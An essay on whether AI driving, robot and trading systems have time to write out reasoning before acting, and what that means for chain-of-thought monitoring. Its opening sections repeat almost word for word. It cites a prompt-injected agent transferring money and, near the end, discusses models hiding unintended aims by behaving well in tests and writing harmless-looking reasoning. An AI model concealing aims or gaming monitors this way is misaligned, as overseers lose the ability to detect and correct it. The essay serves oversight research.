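# Overseeing AI systems that must act too fast to reason in writing

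## Deadlines and what visible reasoning is for

Many AI systems that control something in the world have to act within a short, fixed time. A driving model, for example, takes in camera images, works out a path for the next few seconds, and passes that path to the steering, throttle and brakes. Then it starts again with newer images. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes such a model, which the company has tested on city streets, and gives 100 milliseconds as the typical time limit for one decision. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 1.4 metres in that time.

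Before it settles on a path, the model also writes a sentence or two of English, for instance that it is slowing for a stop sign and will yield to a car from the left. People who oversee the system can read this text to learn what the car is about to do and the stated reason. Writing it takes 70 of the 100 milliseconds. A system that must act faster, or one with a slower model, may not have time to write it.

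### Cycles and deadlines

*Latency* is the time from receiving an input to having the action ready. A *deadline* is the latest moment at which an action is still useful or safe. Vehicles and robots observe, decide and act many times a second, and each round is a *control cycle*.

A model can take longer to run than the control cycle allows. The baseline driving agent in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) had a 50-millisecond cycle, but its model took 89 milliseconds to run, so the agent issued a new command in one cycle and repeated it in the next. Half of the time, the vehicle was acting on a command computed without the latest 50 to 100 milliseconds of camera images.

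Latency as defined here is measured from the arrival of each image, so it also leaves out the time that may pass before a model recognises an obstacle already in view. A system can therefore meet its deadline on every image and still react too late. *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026) adds this detection delay to computing and network delay, and shows that the total can delay the decision until braking or swerving no longer helps.

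### Why text takes time

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It runs its whole network once to produce each token, then adds that token to its input before starting the next, so it must write tokens one at a time. Reading is much faster because the whole input is available from the start and the network can process it in parallel.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, traced these steps through the code of Alpamayo 1, the public release of NVIDIA's model:

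1. One network turns the camera images into numbers. A language model reads these in parallel, together with a text instruction and the car's recent path.
2. The language model writes its reasoning, one token at a time, until it produces a stop token or reaches a length limit.
3. Another network starts from a random sequence of 64 future accelerations and curvatures, a tenth of a second apart. It improves all 64 together, in ten passes.

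A vision-language model is a language model that takes input from an image-reading network. Adding a network that outputs movements makes it a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA. Driving systems use this design to output a path along the road, and robots use it to output arm or hand motions.

For the car tests NVIDIA used five passes in the last step instead of ten, and its published timings fit a simple sum:

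latency ≈ 20 ms + (tokens written + action passes) × 1.75 ms

With 40 tokens of reasoning and five action passes, the total is 99 milliseconds. A version trained to output only the path takes 29 milliseconds. If the model writes the path as text, in 127 tokens, the total rises to 312. A token and an action pass take the same time here, so the total depends on how many must run in sequence. The model needs five passes to plan over six seconds of driving and 40 to write two sentences about it. (Simpler control networks produce an action in a single pass.) These times vary a good deal with the model and the hardware. The successor, Alpamayo 1.5, needed 717 milliseconds per frame until *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reduced that to 151.

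The 29-millisecond version uses *opaque inference*, computation that produces an action without any intermediate step a person can read. Some models do reason in intermediate steps but keep them in their internal numbers, which is called *latent reasoning*.

Developers have models write out their reasoning to improve performance as well as to help overseers. In NVIDIA's simulated tests on 75 difficult scenes, the reasoning model left the road in 11% of them, against 17% for the path-only version. It also had fewer close encounters, 3% against 4%, but that gap is well within the margin of error. A model probably doesn't need to write the text before acting to get this benefit, so commercial interest may not protect the practice. *TacitVLA* (2026) describes a model that learns from reasoning text in training but never waits for the text before acting. It was as successful as a version that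 does wait, with up to 3.4 times lower latency.

### What a monitor can do with the text

*Visible reasoning*, also called chain of thought, is text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes how to use it for oversight. An automated monitor, often another language model, reads the text along with other relevant information and flags anything that looks suspicious or harmful. The surrounding system can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or send the case for closer review.

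The benefit of monitoring an agent's reasoning is easiest to see when the action looks ordinary. One agent that had fallen for instructions planted on a web page wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A bank transfer looks much like any other, and only the stated reason shows that this one is a problem. Because the reasoning is written before the action, a monitor that reads it can detect the transfer in time to stop it, rather than as it happens.

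The same principle applies to driving, though the content is more mundane. *Alpamayo-R1* lists safety checks at run time among the advantages of written reasoning. For example, a *consistency monitor*, which checks that the planned action matches the model's own text, could catch a path that runs straight across a junction when the model has written that the car will yield. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers on reasoning in driving, add that people can compare such text with traffic rules and use it to explain a manoeuvre to passengers. They also warn that a slow, detailed trace can help debugging but harm the driving.

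All of this depends on *faithful reasoning*, meaning text that reflects what actually determined the action. The design of Alpamayo 1 gives some reason for caution. Jeon and colleagues point out that the network that draws the path takes its input from the language model's internal buffers. It therefore works from numbers produced as the model writes, rather than from the words the overseer reads. The two may agree closely, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

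Korbak and Balesni's case for monitoring is strongest for tasks so hard that a model cannot do them without writing things down, and they accept that some dangerous actions need little reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body, likewise says that monitoring will miss harms that require no complex reasoning, and treats it as one of several layers of defence. When a fast system swerves or places a sell order, the action usually needs little reasoning. Short deadlines probably make monitoring even less effective because they push developers to train for brevity, and Korbak and colleagues note that a penalty on length might lead a model to omit important steps from its text.

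Overseers may not get the raw reasoning text anyway. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 steer a real Toyota around a course of cones. The vendors expose at most a short summary of the models' reasoning, which is too little to analyse a mistake, so the researchers added a field to the driving command that required the model to state its reason. This gave them a usable log, but the model writes the stated reason for the log, and it could differ from the model's actual reasoning.

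Then there is the time that the monitor itself needs. For the text to prevent anything, three steps have to fit before the deadline:

time to write + time to check + time to intervene ≤ deadline

*Alpamayo-R1* uses 99 of its 100 milliseconds before any check begins. An automated monitor might save a little time by reading the text while the path network runs, which takes just under 9 milliseconds. A person needs several seconds to read two sentences, and the car makes dozens of further decisions in that time, so a human overseer can only review the reasoning after the fact.

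### Hard and soft deadlines

A late action is a failure if the deadline is *hard*, but only worth less if the deadline is *soft*. *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (Blanco, Russo and colleagues, 2026) defines this distinction precisely for neural networks that share a set of chips. Every hard job must finish by its deadline, even when each computation takes its longest possible time. A late soft job only lowers the quality of service, and the system may delay or cancel soft jobs so that hard ones finish on time.

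*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) classes autonomous vehicles and high-frequency trading as having hard deadlines and chatbots as having soft ones. That seems right as a rough classification, but I would not rely on it much for individual decisions.

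## Deadlines and what visible reasoning is for

Many AI systems that control something in the world have to act within a short, fixed time. A driving model, for example, takes in camera images, works out a path for the next few seconds and passes it to the steering, throttle and brakes. Then it starts again with newer images. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such model, which the company has tested on city streets, and gives 100 milliseconds as the typical time limit for each decision. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 1.4 metres in that time.

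Before the model settles on a path, it also writes a sentence or two of English, for instance that it is slowing for a stop sign and will yield to a car from the left. People who oversee the system can use that text to see what the car is about to do and a stated reason for it. But writing it takes 70 of the 100 milliseconds, and a system with a tighter deadline or a slower model may have no time for it.

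### Cycles and deadlines

*Latency* is the time from receiving an input to having the action ready. A *deadline* is the latest moment an action is still useful or safe. Vehicles and robots observe, decide and act many times a second, and each round is called a *control cycle*.

A model can take longer to run than one control cycle. The baseline driving agent in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) ran on a cycle of 50 milliseconds, but its model took 89, so it issued a new command every other cycle and repeated the old one in the next. Half of the time, the vehicle was acting on a decision made without the latest 50 to 100 milliseconds of camera images.

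Latency in this sense is measured from when an image arrives, so it leaves out the time a model may take to recognise an obstacle. A system can therefore meet its deadline on every image and still react too late. *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026) adds this detection delay to computing and network delay, and shows that delays can push the decision past the point where intervening still helps.

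### Why text takes time

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It runs its whole network once to produce each token, and it can't start the next token until it has added the last one to its input. Reading is much faster because all of the input is available from the start, so the network can process it in parallel.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, traced these steps through the code of Alpamayo 1, the public release of NVIDIA's model:

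1. One network turns the camera images into numbers. A language model reads these in parallel, together with a text instruction and the car's recent path.
2. The language model writes its reasoning, one token at a time, until it produces a stop token or reaches a length limit.
3. Another network starts from a random sequence of 64 future accelerations and curvatures, a tenth of a second apart. It improves all 64 together, in ten passes.

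A vision-language model is a language model that takes input from an image-reading network. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, also has a network that outputs movements, such as a path along the road for a car or arm or hand motions for a robot.

For its own timings NVIDIA used five passes in the last step instead of ten, and the published figures fit a simple sum:

latency ≈ 20 ms + (tokens written + action passes) × 1.75 ms

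The model takes 99 milliseconds to write 40 tokens of reasoning (two sentences) and run five action passes, which produce a path for the next six seconds. A version that outputs only the path takes 29 milliseconds. If the model writes the path as text, in 127 tokens, the total rises to 312. A token and an action pass take the same time here, so the delay depends on how many must run one after another. Simpler control networks produce an action in a single pass. These times vary considerably with the model and the hardware. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time per frame for the successor model, Alpamayo 1.5, from 717 milliseconds to 151.

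The 29-millisecond version uses *opaque inference*, meaning computation that produces an action without any intermediate step a person can read. Some models do reason in intermediate steps, but those steps are stored as internal numbers. This is called *latent reasoning*.

Developers also have models write out their reasoning because it can improve performance. In NVIDIA's simulated tests on 75 difficult scenes, the reasoning model left the road in 11% of them, against 17% for the path-only version. It also had fewer close encounters, 3% against 4%, but that gap is well within the margin of error. It is doubtful that a model must write the text before acting to get this benefit. *TacitVLA* (2026) describes a model that learns from reasoning text in training but never waits for the current text before acting. It matched the success of a version that does wait, at up to 3.4 times lower latency.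 If the text did have to come first, developers would have a commercial reason to keep it.

### What a monitor can do with the text

*Visible reasoning*, also called chain of thought, is text in which a model works towards an answer or action before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes how to use it for oversight. An automated monitor, often another language model, reads the text along with other relevant information and flags anything that looks suspicious or harmful. The surrounding system can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or send the case for closer review.

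The benefit of reading an agent's reasoning is easiest to see when the action looks ordinary. One of their examples of what agents write after falling for instructions planted on a web page is "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The transfer looks much like any other, and only the stated reason reveals the problem. The agent also writes its reasoning before it acts, so a monitor that reads the reasoning can detect the transfer in time to stop it, while one that watches only actions detects it as it happens.

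The same principle applies to driving, though the content is more mundane. *Alpamayo-R1* lists safety checks at run time among the advantages of written reasoning. A *consistency monitor*, which checks that the planned action matches the model's written reasoning, could catch cases where the model writes that the car will yield but plans a path straight across the junction. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers on reasoning in driving, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that people can also compare this reasoning with traffic rules and use it to explain a manoeuvre to passengers. They warn that a slow, detailed trace may help debugging but harm the driving.

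All of this works best with *faithful reasoning*, text that reflects what actually determined the action. As Jeon and colleagues point out, the network that draws the path in Alpamayo 1 takes its input from the language model's internal buffers. These buffers hold the numbers left over from writing the text that the overseer reads. The numbers and the text may agree closely, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

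The case for monitoring is strongest for tasks so hard that a model cannot do them without writing things down. The decisions fast systems make, such as a swerve or a sell order, are usually simpler. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions need little reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise says that monitoring will miss harms that require no complex reasoning, and treats it as one layer of defence among several. Short deadlines probably weaken monitoring further, since they push developers to train for brevity, and Korbak and colleagues think a penalty on length might lead a model to skip important steps in its text.

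Overseers may not get the raw text of a model's reasoning anyway. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 steer a real Toyota around a course of cones. The vendors provide at most a short summary of these models' reasoning, which is too little to analyse a mistake, so the researchers added a field to the driving command in which the model had to state its reason. This gave them a usable log, but a model can fill in such a field without having reasoned that way.

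Then there is the time that the monitor itself needs. For the text to prevent anything, three steps have to fit before the deadline:

time to write + time to check + time to intervene ≤ deadline

NVIDIA's model uses 99 of its 100 milliseconds before any check begins. An automated monitor might gain a little time by reading the text while the path network runs, which takes just under 9 milliseconds. A person needs several seconds to read two sentences, and by then the car has made dozens more decisions, so a human overseer can only review the text after the car has acted.

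### Hard deadlines, soft deadlines and the slow tail

An action that misses a *hard* deadline is a failure, while one that misses a *soft* deadline is only worth less. *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (Blanco, Russo and colleagues, 2026) defines these terms precisely for neural networks that share a set of chips. Every hard job must finish by its deadline, even when each computation takes its longest possible time. A late soft job only lowers the quality of service, and the system may delay or cancel soft jobs so that hard ones finish on time.

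*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) classes autonomous vehicles and high-frequency trading as having hard deadlines and chatbots as having soft ones. This is a useful first division, but a single system can face both kinds. A driving model plans a path about six seconds ahead, so on an empty road a car that misses one cycle can keep following the previous path with little risk. If a child steps off the kerb, missing a cycle may determine whether the car hits them. Designers cannot know in advance which cycle will matter, so they have to treat every cycle's deadline as hard.

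A good average does not help much here. Pei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SlackDrive*, scored a driving model by a rule under which a path counts only if it arrives in time:

score = average of *q* × 1[latency ≤ limit]

Here *q* is the quality of the path, and the bracket equals 1 if the path is on time and 0 if it is late. The model ran under a fluctuating load, as it would on an onboard computer that is also running other programs. At full size it took 226 milliseconds per frame against a limit of 180, so none of its paths counted, however good they were. It might have met the limit on an idle chip.

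Engineers therefore look at the slowest cases. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025), an industry benchmark, judges driving tasks by the latency that 99.9% of runs stay within, and an in-car chatbot by the latency that 90% stay within. Even a system that meets its deadline 99.9% of the time will, at ten decisions a second, be late about once every 100 seconds. The benchmark doesn't set a stricter threshold because rarer delays take much longer to measure.

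Slow cases also tend to cluster. In *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, Maciejewski (2026) fed more than a year of real exchange data into a simulated trading system that spent exactly 32 microseconds on each packet. Because packets arrive in bursts, some had to queue, and the slowest 1% took at least four to five times as long as the processing itself.

Written reasoning is another source of occasional slow responses. The number of passes needed to produce an action is fixed, but the number of reasoning tokens varies and may well be higher for an unusual scene. An engineer who must guarantee the deadline has to allow time for the longest text that the length limit permits.

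### Four sectors

Time scales differ widely between fields. In trading, *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015 to measure how much sooner the winner of a race to trade acts than the first loser. That margin serves as a deadline, though rivals set it and nobody knows it beforehand.

| Sector | Deadline | Cost of missing it |
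|---|---|---|
| Automated trading | 5–10 microseconds, the most common winning margin (Aquilina and colleagues) | About £2 in an average race; about $5 billion a year across global equity markets |
| Driving | Typically 100 milliseconds per decision (*Alpamayo-R1*) | In one low-speed test, 2.4 metres travelled while the model planned (Ramabadran and colleagues) |
| Robot control | Milliseconds, depending on the machine and the task | The robot stops to wait, or carries on with a motion based on an old image |
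| Cyber defence | Seconds to minutes, depending on how fast the intruder moves | The intruder reaches more machines or data |

The rows for robots and cyber defence give only orders of magnitude, because no single figure covers both a warehouse arm and a walking machine, or both a slow intruder and a fast one. In the driving test, the delay used up road and also led the control software to reject a turn that had been valid. By the time the model had planned the turn, the car's steering no longer matched the start of the planned path.

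NVIDIA's driving model takes 1.75 milliseconds to produce a single token, which is at least 175 times as long as the usual margin in a trading race. No foreseeable speed-up would close that gap, so a trading system can't reason visibly at the moment of a trade. A defender with half a minute can read a good deal of text. Driving and robotics fall in between, and there may or may not be time for a few dozen tokens.

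When written reasoning comes too late or not at all, overseers have four substitutes. A *precommitted plan* is a plan or rule that people or the system fix in advance, so that the action can be checked against it. A *safety envelope* is a set of hard limits that a simple, separate mechanism enforces on every action, with a *fallback*, such as braking to a stop, if a check fails. An *activation monitor* reads a model's internal numbers while it runs and raises an alarm, usually using a *probe*, a small classifier trained on those numbers. An *offline audit* examines recorded decisions afterward, when there is no deadline.

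## When a deadline leaves no time for visible reasoning

The argument for these substitutes is about time. Let T be the time between an input and the deadline for acting on it.

1. The action is due within T.
2. Computing the action and writing out the reasoning together take longer than T.
3. So the system acts without written reasoning.
4. So nobody, human or machine, can read the reasoning before the action.
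5. So overseers need some other way to check or limit the action.

Engineers can measure whether the first two steps are true of a given system. The other three are inferences, and each has gaps.

The sum for NVIDIA's driving model has a general form, which holds for any model that writes before it acts:

latency = action path + tokens ÷ tokens per second

The action path is all the work the model must do even if it writes nothing, such as reading the images and computing the movement. For Alpamayo-R1 it takes 29 milliseconds, and the model writes about 570 tokens per second. Rearranging the formula gives the longest text that fits:

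tokens that fit = (T − action path) × tokens per second

With a deadline of 100 milliseconds, that comes to the 40 tokens of NVIDIA's timings.

A deadline rules out written reasoning only when the system has enough time to act but not enough to write out its reasoning as well. If the steps needed to act already take too long, the system will miss the deadline even without the written reasoning.

### Measured latencies

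Writing out its reasoning can make a model much slower to act. In *DualCoT-VLA*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) timed three robot models with the same backbone on one H100, a data-centre GPU. The model that went straight from images to movement took 76 milliseconds, while the one that wrote its reasoning first took 3,179, nearly all of it in the language model.

The paper's design took 83 milliseconds. It adds 20 slots to the main model's input, 16 for the layout of the scene and four for the plan, and the model fills them all in the same pass that reads the images. During training, a separate small language model had to produce the full written plan from the four plan slots, which forced the main model to put the plan there. The robot runs without the small model. On LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the added slots raised the success rate from 96.5% to 98.8%.

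This is latent reasoning, so by default an overseer has nothing to read. But Zhong and colleagues ran the small language model on the four slots afterwards, and it produced a readable account of the robot's progress, the positions of objects and the next step. They give an example but no measure of how often such text is accurate.

Jeon and colleagues measured each stage of Alpamayo 1 on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer for AI work. The model wrote 10.12 tokens per second and took about four seconds to produce a single path. It usually wrote 11 to 20 tokens, so the text accounts for between one and two of those seconds. Even without the text, the model would need at least two seconds on this machine, about 20 times the usual driving deadline.

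Alpamayo 1 can propose several paths at once, and by default it writes a separate text for each. Jeon and colleagues also had it write one text for six paths and removed some unnecessary memory copying, which together cut the time from 13.33 seconds to 4.10. The simulated driving stayed about as good. The paths also stayed about as varied, because much of the variety comes from the random sequence each path starts from. But a text shared by six paths can't explain why the car takes one of them instead of another.

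### Training on text without waiting for it

*TacitVLA* tests whether the action needs to wait for the text at all. Reasoning text can do three jobs in a VLA:

- In training, it is something for the model to predict, and learning to predict it changes how the network represents a scene.
- In long tasks, it can serve as memory. A robot that has to press a button four times needs a record of its presses, because the current camera image may not show them.
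- At the moment of action, it is an input to the network that computes the movement.

Only the last job delays the action. To separate it from the others, *TacitVLA* compares three versions of the same model, trained on the same data. In the first, the action network waits for the reasoning text and can use it along with the camera images and the instruction. The second, also called TacitVLA, blocks the link from the text to the action network but is otherwise the same. The third never trains on reasoning text.

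The model writes its text from the same images and instruction that the action network already has. The text therefore gives the action network the benefit of extra computation but no new information, so the network could plausibly act without it.

In the memory tasks TacitVLA still writes, but it does so while the arm carries out the movement it has just computed. The next action has to wait only if writing takes longer than moving:

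latency = action path + max(0, writing time − movement time)

In these tests writing always finished first. In driving and on LIBERO, where later decisions don't use the text, TacitVLA writes nothing.

The latencies below are averages in milliseconds on one H100. The time available is how long the robot or car spends on one set of movements before it needs the next.

| Task | Time available | TacitVLA | Version that waits for text |
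|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in simulation | 100 | 127 | 269 |
| LIBERO, arm tasks | 250 | 147 | 495 |
| RoboMME, counting tasks | 800 | 127 | 220 |
| RMBench, long arm tasks | 7,000–11,200 | 169–171 | 236–294 |

Of these four cases, LIBERO is the only one where writing out the reasoning makes an otherwise on-time action late. In the two memory benchmarks, the versions with and without written reasoning both have time to spare. In driving, both miss the 100-millisecond step, so removing the text would not be enough to meet the deadline unless someone also shortened the action path.

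TacitVLA and the version that waits performed almost equally well. On a harder variant of LIBERO with changed cameras, lighting and starting positions, the version without reasoning succeeded in 67.6% of cases, the version that waits in 73.5% and TacitVLA in 72.9%. In the same order, the success rates on a button-pressing task that depends on memory were 7.7%, 73.3% and 74.3%, and the overall driving scores were 46.4%, 52.3% and 52.5%.

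The collision results are less reassuring. TacitVLA caused a collision in 6.7% of drives, compared with 5.5% for the version that waits and 6.9% for the one trained without reasoning. It drove 0.87 kilometres per at-fault collision or departure from the road, the same as the version trained without reasoning and less than the 1.01 kilometres for the version that waits. On these measures, learning from the text gave little or no benefit unless the action network could also read it.

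The gap of 1.2 points is about 16 of 1,323 drives. It is larger than the variation between repeated runs, but there was only one trained model of each kind, and a second training run might give a different result. The gap is weak evidence that waiting for the text makes driving safer, and a reason not to treat the two versions as equivalent in a car.

A real car would also keep moving while the model computes. At 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour), it travels 3.2 metres in 127 milliseconds and 6.7 metres in 269. The simulator apparently holds the scene still during computation, since both versions deliver a new path at every 100-millisecond step despite taking longer than that. If so, the lower collision rate of the version that waits doesn't account for the extra 3.5 metres a real car would travel before receiving its new path.

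### How firm is the deadline?

Designers often choose the deadline T, although the argument treats it as given. On LIBERO, the model outputs ten movements at a time, and the robot carries out five, which takes 250 milliseconds, before it queries the model again. Carrying out all ten would allow 500 milliseconds, just enough for the version that writes first, which takes 495. But the arm would then move for twice as long on the basis of one image. That may be acceptable for putting a bowl on a plate, but much less so near a person's hands.

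An operator who wants written reasoning before every action could also get it by halving the car's speed. At 45 kilometres an hour, a car travels 3.4 metres in the 269 milliseconds the slower model needs, about as far as it travels at 90 while the faster model responds. Few people would accept half speed on a motorway, but it is reasonable for a delivery robot or a vehicle in a yard.

A trading firm can't extend the deadline, because its rivals set it. A walking robot has little room to extend its deadline, since it falls over if its corrections come too late. So neither has time to reason in writing. In driving and arm control, the lack of time partly reflects what developers and customers are willing to give up.

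### Acting before anyone reads

Even when written reasoning doesn't fit within the deadline, a slow model can write while a fast one acts. Tang and colleagues describe systems in which a language model reasons at a low rate and a separate controller acts at a high one. Jeon and colleagues say that Alpamayo's four seconds can be acceptable when a lightweight driving model runs beside it.

The slow model's text then describes an earlier scene than the one the fast controller is reacting to. If the slow model writes that the car will overtake a lorry, the manoeuvre takes several seconds, so a monitor can read the text and object before most of it has happened. If a child runs out after the slow model took its last image, the fast controller reacts alone and the text contains nothing about the child. Monitors can therefore still read plans in advance, but not the reasons for sudden reactions.

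A system can also act first and write later. TacitVLA could produce its driving text while the car is already following the new path, and its developers did this to illustrate their results. By the time the text is ready, the car has probably moved on to another path, so the text comes too late to serve as a warning. It is still useful as a record, but it can be at most a second account of the same scene, because the action network never received it as input.

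Even when reasoning text arrives in time, someone or something has to read it. NVIDIA has built an automated judge, AlpaJudge, to score the reasoning of its driving models. One version checks whether the text fits the images and the car's behaviour. *英伟达博客发声*, a November 2026 article from the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), reports that this version also takes as input what the car did next. It is therefore used for training and later evaluation, not for live driving decisions.

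Developers may also leave out written reasoning even when the system has time for it. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a driving model with 68 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), compared with about 10 billion for Alpamayo 1. The smaller model scored higher than both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's own driving simulator. If models without written reasoning drive as well and cost far less to run, many developers will choose them whatever the deadline.

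NVIDIA presents its larger models mainly as teachers. Its *LLM Info* describes them as cloud models that developers can use to train compact ones for the car. Written reasoning can therefore help train a driving model but be unavailable when that model drives. So overseers may need other checks even when there is time to write reasoning out, and the case for those checks is stronger than the claim that there is no time.

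### Reasoning only when needed

One objection to the whole argument is that the shortage of time for written reasoning is temporary. Models can write out their reasoning less often, more briefly or faster, and developers are working on all three.

NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model small enough to run on a car's own computer. It writes reasoning only when needed. The post's summary gives a time of 160 to 190 milliseconds from camera input to finished path, but doesn't state whether the model writes anything in that time. At 25 metres per second, the car travels 4.0 to 4.8 metres before the path is ready. The delay is far shorter than the four seconds its predecessor took on a desktop machine, but still above 100 milliseconds.

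The model itself selects whether to write an explanation. In routine driving, according to 雷峰网, it outputs a single marker meaning "nothing unusual" and then computes the path. In a complicated scene, it writes a full explanation first. It learned the difference from examples labelled by NVIDIA's software, which placed explanations at the moments when a car's behaviour changed, such as when it began to brake. NVIDIA has not disclosed any separate component that rates the risk of a scene.

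Other driving models make a similar choice. *STEER* (2026) describes one that first chooses between a reasoning route and a direct route, and learns to do so without labels of scene complexity. Another, AutoVLA, is trained with reinforcement learning that discourages reasoning in simple scenes, according to *BLUE* (2026).

This saves computation, but it helps oversight less than the average latency suggests. If a model with TacitVLA's driving latencies wrote in one frame out of ten, its average latency would be about 141 milliseconds, but each frame with text would still take 269. Those frames show the complicated scenes, where a delay is most likely to matter. Tang and colleagues give a latency range of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds for such adaptive systems.

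The model's judgement also determines what overseers can read. If it fails to notice a cyclist, it will probably treat the scene as routine and write nothing, so an investigator trying to understand the failure would have no reasoning to read. A separate trigger, such as a simple sensor that forces the model to write whenever something is close, would reduce this problem. Tang and colleagues recommend testing the trigger's reliability as well as the quality of the reasoning.

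Shorter text avoids some of these difficulties. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) replaces sentences with two to six tokens, each standing for a driving intention. At Alpamayo-R1's writing speed, these take between 4 and 11 milliseconds, so a model could write them in every frame. A consistency monitor could still compare the stated intention with the path, but most of the reason for the intention would be lost, since a code for yielding has little room to identify the other vehicle or explain why it has priority.

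### Faster writing

Software can speed up the writing itself. Dinh (2026), in *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving*, observes that most of Alpamayo's reasoning is predictable from the car's recent motion, and that only a few tokens depend on new evidence about something unexpected. A faster model therefore writes the routine parts and the original model writes the rest, which makes the reasoning step about four times as fast. If the same saving applied to the slower version in the *TacitVLA* tests, its driving latency would fall from 269 milliseconds to about 162.

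New chips offer much larger gains. The fastest is the HC1 from the start-up Taalas, which has one language model, Llama 3.1 8B, built permanently into its circuits. It generates up to 17,000 tokens per second, according to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026). The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports that the same model runs at about 2,000 tokens per second on chips from Cerebras and about 600 on those from Groq.

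For larger models, *The 'Need for Speed' in AI Inference* (Parekh, 2026) reports benchmarks of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip. SemiAnalysis' *ultra high interactivity on nvidia* reports that special software nearly doubled the previous best single-user speed on ordinary GPUs. The table converts these speeds into the time needed to generate 40 tokens, the length of the two sentences that Alpamayo-R1 writes.

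| Hardware | Tokens per second for one user | Time for 40 tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark, running Alpamayo 1 | 10 | 4.0 s | Jeon and colleagues |
| Eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs | 340 | 118 ms | SemiAnalysis |
| OpenAI Jalapeño, running DeepSeek R1 | over 700 | under 57 ms | Parekh |
| OpenAI Jalapeño, running GPT-OSS | about 1,400 | 29 ms | Parekh |
| Cerebras, running Llama 3.1 8B | about 2,000 | 20 ms | The Weekly Kaitchup |
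| Taalas HC1, running Llama 3.1 8B | about 17,000 | 2.4 ms | CNX Software |

The rows show that 40 tokens in under 100 milliseconds is no longer unusual on specialised hardware. They can't be used to rank the chips, because the models differ greatly in size.

This is a serious reply for driving. Alpamayo 2 Edge has a smaller language model than the one in the HC1, so a chip that writes that model's explanations in a few milliseconds seems feasible. However, heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls the HC1 a technology demonstrator, and a carmaker that built a model into silicon could not fully replace it with a software update. The other fast systems run in data centres, so using them from a car would add network delay. Faster writing also would not speed up the action path. Even with instant text, the driving model in the *TacitVLA* tests would still need 127 milliseconds.

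Written reasoning could soon be fast enough for robot arms that need new movements a few times a second, much as it could for cars. But the fastest control loops, which correct a robot's balance every few milliseconds, leave time for a few dozen tokens at most, even at the HC1's speed.

High-frequency trading is too fast for written reasoning even on the HC1, which takes 59 microseconds to write one token. The fastest trader usually wins by only 5 to 10 microseconds. Writing two sentences in 10 microseconds would require four million tokens per second, about 235 times the HC1's speed. A trading firm can still have a model reason at length about its strategy before the market opens.

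In cyber defence, an AI system usually already has time to write out its reasoning before it must act. In half a minute, the eight B200s in the table could produce about 10,000 tokens, which an automated monitor can read quickly. A human analyst reads perhaps 120 words in the same time, and faster chips won't increase that number.

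## What a fast model can work out without writing it down

A driving model that acts without written reasoning can go wrong in several ways, and the missing text matters more for some than for others. The model may make a mistake, such as taking a shadow for a kerb. It may have learned a shortcut, such as stopping when the car ahead stops rather than when the light is red, which works until there is no car ahead of it at a red light. Or it may have an aim that its developers did not intend, and hide it by behaving well whenever it recognises a test.

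Developers can find mistakes and shortcuts by testing the model on many scenes, including some where the shortcut and the proper rule lead to different actions. Written reasoning would help them find the cause, but they can do this testing without it. A concealed aim is harder to find by testing, because the model may behave differently in tests. But to hide an aim, the model has to work out whether anyone is watching, what would give it away and when to act. If it can't do this without writing, then having no time to write limits its ability to hide an aim, even though it also leaves overseers without reasoning to read.

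### Why hard tasks force a model to write

Korbak and colleagues argue for such a limit. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that pass their input up through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layers below it have computed, for the current token and earlier ones, but nothing passes back down. A result at the top of the stack can reach the bottom again only if the model writes a token and reads it back in. The text therefore serves as working memory, and a long enough chain of steps must pass through it.

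Models need to write on hard tasks because of their architecture. People can understand what current models write because these models learn from human text and so tend to use words as people do, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this. Even when the text is understandable, it might show harmless steps while the model does the rest internally. Models also tend to write out easy reasoning they could do internally, but further training could remove this tendency.

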